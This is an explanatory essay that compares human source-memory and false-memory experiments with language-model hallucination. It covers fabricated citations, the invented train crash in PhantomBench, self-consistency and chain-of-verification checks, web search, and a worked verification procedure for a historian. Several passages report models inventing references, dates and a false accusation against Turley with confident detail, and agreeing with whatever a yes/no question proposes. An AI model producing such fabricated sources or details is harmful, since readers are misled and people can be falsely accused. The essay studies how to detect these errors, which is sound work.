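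Researchers could test this by asking a model for rare events with and without reasoning, using kinds of event for which they have a complete list of real cases. They would first push the model to name as many events as possible, to measure what it can retrieve, and then let it decide which to report. If reasoning helps as the cognitive interview does, it should lead the model to name more real events when pushed and report few extra false ones when free to choose. If reasoning mainly makes invented events seem more convincing, the model should also report more of those when free to choose.

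## Does checking the source of a memory work for models too?

Searching for longer gives a witness or a model more possible answers, and some of them will be false. Either can still check each answer before reporting it. People catch some of their false memories this way, but the checks that work for them rely on information that a language model may not have.

### Picture, text, both or neither?

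In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a picture and then had them read a description of it. For half the people, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some people then took a yes/no test, which asked whether each object had been in the picture. Others took a source test, which asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither.

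*And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) reports that the misleading description led people taking the yes/no test to say extra objects were in the picture, but had no such effect on people taking the source test.

The people who took the yes/no test may have known that they had only read about an object, but said yes because they trusted the text. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment, which asked people whether they remembered seeing each object, and got the same result.

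Nuest suspected that the source test worked because people took it soon after reading the text, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. He repeated the second experiment with a week's delay, and the source test still prevented the error. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people.

The source test, which doesn't add anything to a person's memory, seems to work because people often still know that they read about an object but don't use that knowledge when they only have to answer yes or no.

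### Expecting to remember a picture

People can also reject a false memory because it lacks something that a true one would have. Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, played DRM word lists to Harvard students. As they heard each word, some students saw it written down and others saw a line drawing of it. On a later test, the students said they had come across these shares of the items:

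| | Experiment 1, words | Experiment 1, drawings | Experiment 2, words | Experiment 2, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the lists | 73% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Related lures | 47% | 17% | 66% | 35% |
| Unrelated new items | 27% | 4% | 28% | 8% |

The drawings greatly reduced false alarms to the lures without reducing hits. The likely reason is what Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) call the *distinctiveness heuristic* in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*. A student who has studied drawings expects to remember a drawing of anything that was on the lists. If *needle* appears on the test and no drawing comes to mind, the student rejects it.

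However, the students who saw drawings also accepted fewer unrelated items, so they seem to have become stricter overall. When Israel and Schacter subtracted the false alarms to unrelated items, the drawings reduced false recognition of lures only from 20% to 13% in the first experiment and from 38% to 27% in the second. Neither reduction was statistically significant. The evidence that drawings make people demand more proof is stronger than the evidence that they specifically remove the illusion of having heard the lure.

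Drawings may reduce false memories because they are oddly paired with the words, which gives people something unusual to look for in their memories. Smith and Hunt (2019), in *When do pictures reduce false memory?*, asked people to name the drawings, and on average only 44% gave the word that a drawing was meant to show. In one experiment, students saw a mismatched word instead of a drawing, such as "tongue" when they heard "taste". This also reduced false alarms to the lures, although they recognised fewer of the real words too. In three further experiments, which used lists of items from the same category, pictures that clearly matched the words did not reduce false alarms.

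### Can people give up an implanted memory?

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to undo false memories of whole events. The participants' parents supplied two true childhood events and two plausible ones that had not happened. According to the news site Inverse, 52 people took part.

Interviewers asked each participant about the events three times. *Unringing the bell*, a paper about debriefing people after such experiments, describes two versions of the interviews. In the milder version, the interviewer did little more than build rapport and say that the stories came from the participant's parents. In the stronger version, the interviewer also had participants imagine the events, praised any details they gave and urged them to try harder. After three interviews, the false memory rate was 27% with the milder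 version and 56% with the stronger one.

The researchers then pointed out to participants that what seems like a memory may really come from a photograph or a family story. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated interviews can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been after the first interview. These steps had less effect on true memories.

A year later the rate was only 5%, but by then the researchers had told everyone which events were false. The earlier drop is better evidence for the technique, although an interviewer who brings up false memories also hints to participants that one of their stories may be false.

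Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, ran a larger test with a comparison group. They asked 294 people which of a list of childhood events had happened to them. Each participant was later told they had confirmed five events, when they had confirmed only four. The researchers then gave half of the participants training about the sources of memories and the other half an unrelated task. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the comparison group believed in or remembered the false fifth event.

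The training may have failed because participants thought they were relying on their own previous answers, whereas participants in the earlier experiment could blame a parent or a photograph for a false memory. The result may also be weak evidence about vivid memories, since only ten people had a false memory before the training, while 44 believed in the event without remembering it.

Encouraging doubt can also make people reject true memories. Bücken and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had received no misleading information gave fewer correct answers after a warning about it. A short film explaining how memory errors happen did not have this effect.

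### Can a model say where it read something?

These remedies work only if people have kept some evidence that a better question can bring out. Someone who read about an object may remember reading about it. But a model trained in the usual way has no record of which documents its knowledge came from. If a user asks where it learned about a bridge collapse, it can generate the kind of source that usually accompanies such a report. The false accusation against Turley, for example, included a newspaper's name and a date.

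*HALLUHARD* includes something like a source test, because its instructions ask models to cite a source for every factual claim. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered the research questions without web search, Fan and colleagues found that 38.6% of its claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% had content that the source did not support. They did not ask the same questions without requiring sources, so we can't tell whether the requirement made the claims more or less accurate. But a reader couldn't take a citation as evidence that a claim was true.

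A source test should work better for text in the model's context than for material it learned in training. If a user supplies two reports and asks which one mentioned a red car, the model can look back at both. It may not be able to retrieve the source of something it learned in training.

Expecting vivid detail could be misleading. The students who had seen drawings rejected a lure when no drawing came to mind, but a model can produce a date, a cause and a driver's name for almost any accident. Mistral 7B gave an exact date and an airport for the invented train crash in *PhantomBench*, which would have made a reader who used detail as a sign of truth more confident in the story.

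Warning a model that it sometimes fabricates can make it more cautious, as the experiments on abstention suggest, but the warning can't supply a missing source.

### Questioning the same model several times

Details can still help reveal a fabrication if the model gives them more than once, because invented details often change from one answer to the next.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) based a test on this idea in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They asked several models for five books or papers on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each model's 1,000 titles. The searches suggested that 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were invented.

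They then tried two ways of getting the models to identify their own inventions:

- Direct questions asked whether the work existed. The researchers repeated each question ten times and counted how often the model said yes.
- Indirect questions asked who wrote it. The researchers asked three times in separate conversations, then had the model judge how far the lists of authors agreed.

The indirect questions are based on police interviewing. Detectives are supposed to interview witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

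For GPT-4, the indirect questions separated real from invented titles about as well as the best direct one, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887 respectively. The indirect questions did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both approaches gave the best result for every model.

The indirect questions failed when the title suggested an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named the same two authors, who had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model could make a similar mistake about an invented bridge collapse by blaming a flood every time. Questions about details that the name doesn't suggest, such as the year or the company that built the bridge, are therefore better.

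The test can also reject real works, because a model may have learned that a book exists but not who wrote it. This matters more for rare events, which a model may have learned very little about.

### Checking a list one item at a time

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own lists. The method has four steps:

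1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in that answer.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the first answer to fit.

For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an early open model, with 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The average results were:

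| | True names per list | False names per list | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Checked with the first answer in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Checked without the first answer in view | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |

The best version removed about 11 false names for every true one. Checking worked better when the model could not see its first answer, probably because a model that can see an earlier mistake tends to repeat it. Hiding the first answer is still a sensible precaution with newer models, since GPT-5.2 also repeated some of its own wrong references.

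Even after the best check, almost two-thirds of the names were wrong. The model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, but that isn't good enough to clean up a list that is only 17% true. If a check keeps 70% of the true items and 30% of the false ones, such a list ends up about 32% true, which is close to what happened. If only 5% of the items are true at first, as may happen with very rare events, the same check raises the share to just 11%.

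In the newer check, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Like Dhuliawala and colleagues' method, this check adds no new information, so both can miss a falsehood that the model produces every time.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions worked better than yes/no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed. This seems to conflict with *PhantomBench*, where GPT-OSS rarely accepted invented names when asked whether they existed, but usually gave a location when asked where they were.

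The two results can be reconciled because the tests checked for different errors. Hillary Clinton exists and only her birthplace is in doubt, so an open question exposes the mistake without suggesting an answer. But asking "Where did this bridge collapse?" implies that it did. When an event may be invented, it makes sense to ask first whether it happened and then ask open questions about the details several times. Agrawal and colleagues succeeded in combining direct and indirect questions, which gives this approach some support.

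### What does a web search add?

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test on biographies, a system that could search the web was still more accurate on very rare facts than the model that checked its own answers. A search may find facts that the model never learned and so can't check.

Fan and colleagues tested two newer models with and without search. The average error rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But the benefit varied a lot by subject:

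| Error rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's answers about law, and Claude made slightly more errors in programming with search than without it. Web access therefore does not guarantee a more accurate answer.

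On the research questions, search was better at preventing wrong references than at preventing claims that the reference did not support:

| | Faulty references | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A model might find a paper but have to guess what was in it. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Claude did better on content. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources that were easier to read.

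The automatic judge could also be wrong. In a small sample, it agreed with human reviewers on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. Occasional mistakes like these can't explain the difference between roughly 84% and 30%, but small differences between models may mean little.

These results suggest that, for rare events, search will be better at catching an accident that never happened than at correcting the details of one that did. The person checking also has to open the source, because it may contradict the claim. Bing's chatbot repeated an accusation against Turley and cited the column in which he denied it.

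### When do two sources count as two?

Courts value corroboration because two witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have talked to each other.

Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases* describes a 2008 experiment that created this problem deliberately. Two people watched a video of a burglary on the same screen, but saw different versions through different polarised glasses. They then answered 12 questions together, including four about details that differed between the versions. Any answer they agreed on for those four contradicted what at least one of them had seen.

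Asking one model the same question ten times is like interviewing one witness ten times. If the answers agree, the answer is stable, but it may still be false. A second model may be a better check, but if both models were trained on the same web pages, they can repeat the same myth or make the same obvious guess.

Websites can also copy one another. Five pages that repeat one newspaper story provide little more evidence than the story alone. If the story began as a model's fabrication, a search may lead back to another user's conversation with a chatbot. A newspaper report from the time and an engineer's report on the bridge are much better corroboration, because the reporter and the engineer probably learned about the collapse in different ways.

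### Could a model learn its sources?

Developers could try to give a model a source memory by labelling every document in its training text and training the model to state the label with each fact. Such a label would be closer to what people use in a source test than a citation from an ordinary model is. But the model would have to learn the label as well as the fact, and if a document appears only once, the model may remember neither the event nor the label and could invent both.

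A label would still be useful if it led to a real document, because a reader could check it. To test whether a model has learned its sources, researchers could train it on invented events, each described in one labelled document, then ask about those events and about others that appear in no document. A model with a working source memory should give the right label for the events in its training text and no label for the others. If it gives labels just as often for both, it has only learned what a citation looks like.

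Another approach is to search the training text for what the model wrote. This doesn't rely on the model's memory, but it requires access to the text. *PhantomBench* did something similar to screen its invented names. But finding a name in the text doesn't confirm what the model wrote about it. In *HALOGEN*, some of the software packages that models invented had names that public code used for something else. A search might also find the right bridge and the right year in different documents, neither of which says that the bridge fell.

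### One request, step by step

Suppose a local historian wants to know about bridge collapses in her county. She could ask a model to list ten, with dates and newspaper sources, but that request presupposes that ten exist and invites the model to invent the sources. The experiments suggest a better procedure:

1. **Ask whether there are any.** She writes, "Do you know of any bridge collapses in this county? It's fine to say no or that you aren't sure." She sets no number. The model names Mill Lane, Station Road, Abbey Bridge and Ferry Bridge.
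2. **Check each one separately.** She starts a new conversation for each bridge, so that the model can't see its list. She asks whether the bridge ever collapsed and, if the model says yes, when. She repeats this twice in further new conversations. The model consistently dates Mill Lane to 1954 and Abbey Bridge to 1987. It gives three different years for Station Road and does not recognise a collapse at Ferry Bridge.
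3. **Search for all four.** She includes the two doubtful ones because a model can be unsure about a real event. For Mill Lane, she finds a newspaper report and the findings of an official inquiry, both from 1954. For Station Road, she finds a newspaper report from 1978. For Abbey Bridge, she finds that a flood closed the bridge in 1987 and that it reopened the next month. She finds nothing about Ferry Bridge.
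4. **Write down only what the sources support.** She lists Mill Lane as well supported and Station Road as resting on one report, with the year from the newspaper and not from the model. She removes Abbey Bridge, and notes that she could not confirm Ferry Bridge.

If she had relied only on the model's consistency, she would have kept Abbey Bridge, which never collapsed, and discarded Station Road, which did. The example is invented, and the evidence for its steps comes from separate experiments, so we don't know how accurate the whole procedure would be.

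Finding nothing about Ferry Bridge doesn't prove that it never fell, because the only record of a small collapse may be in a local archive that nobody has put online. The historian should also search for collapses in the county without using the model's list, since checking its four suggestions won't reveal any collapses missing from it.
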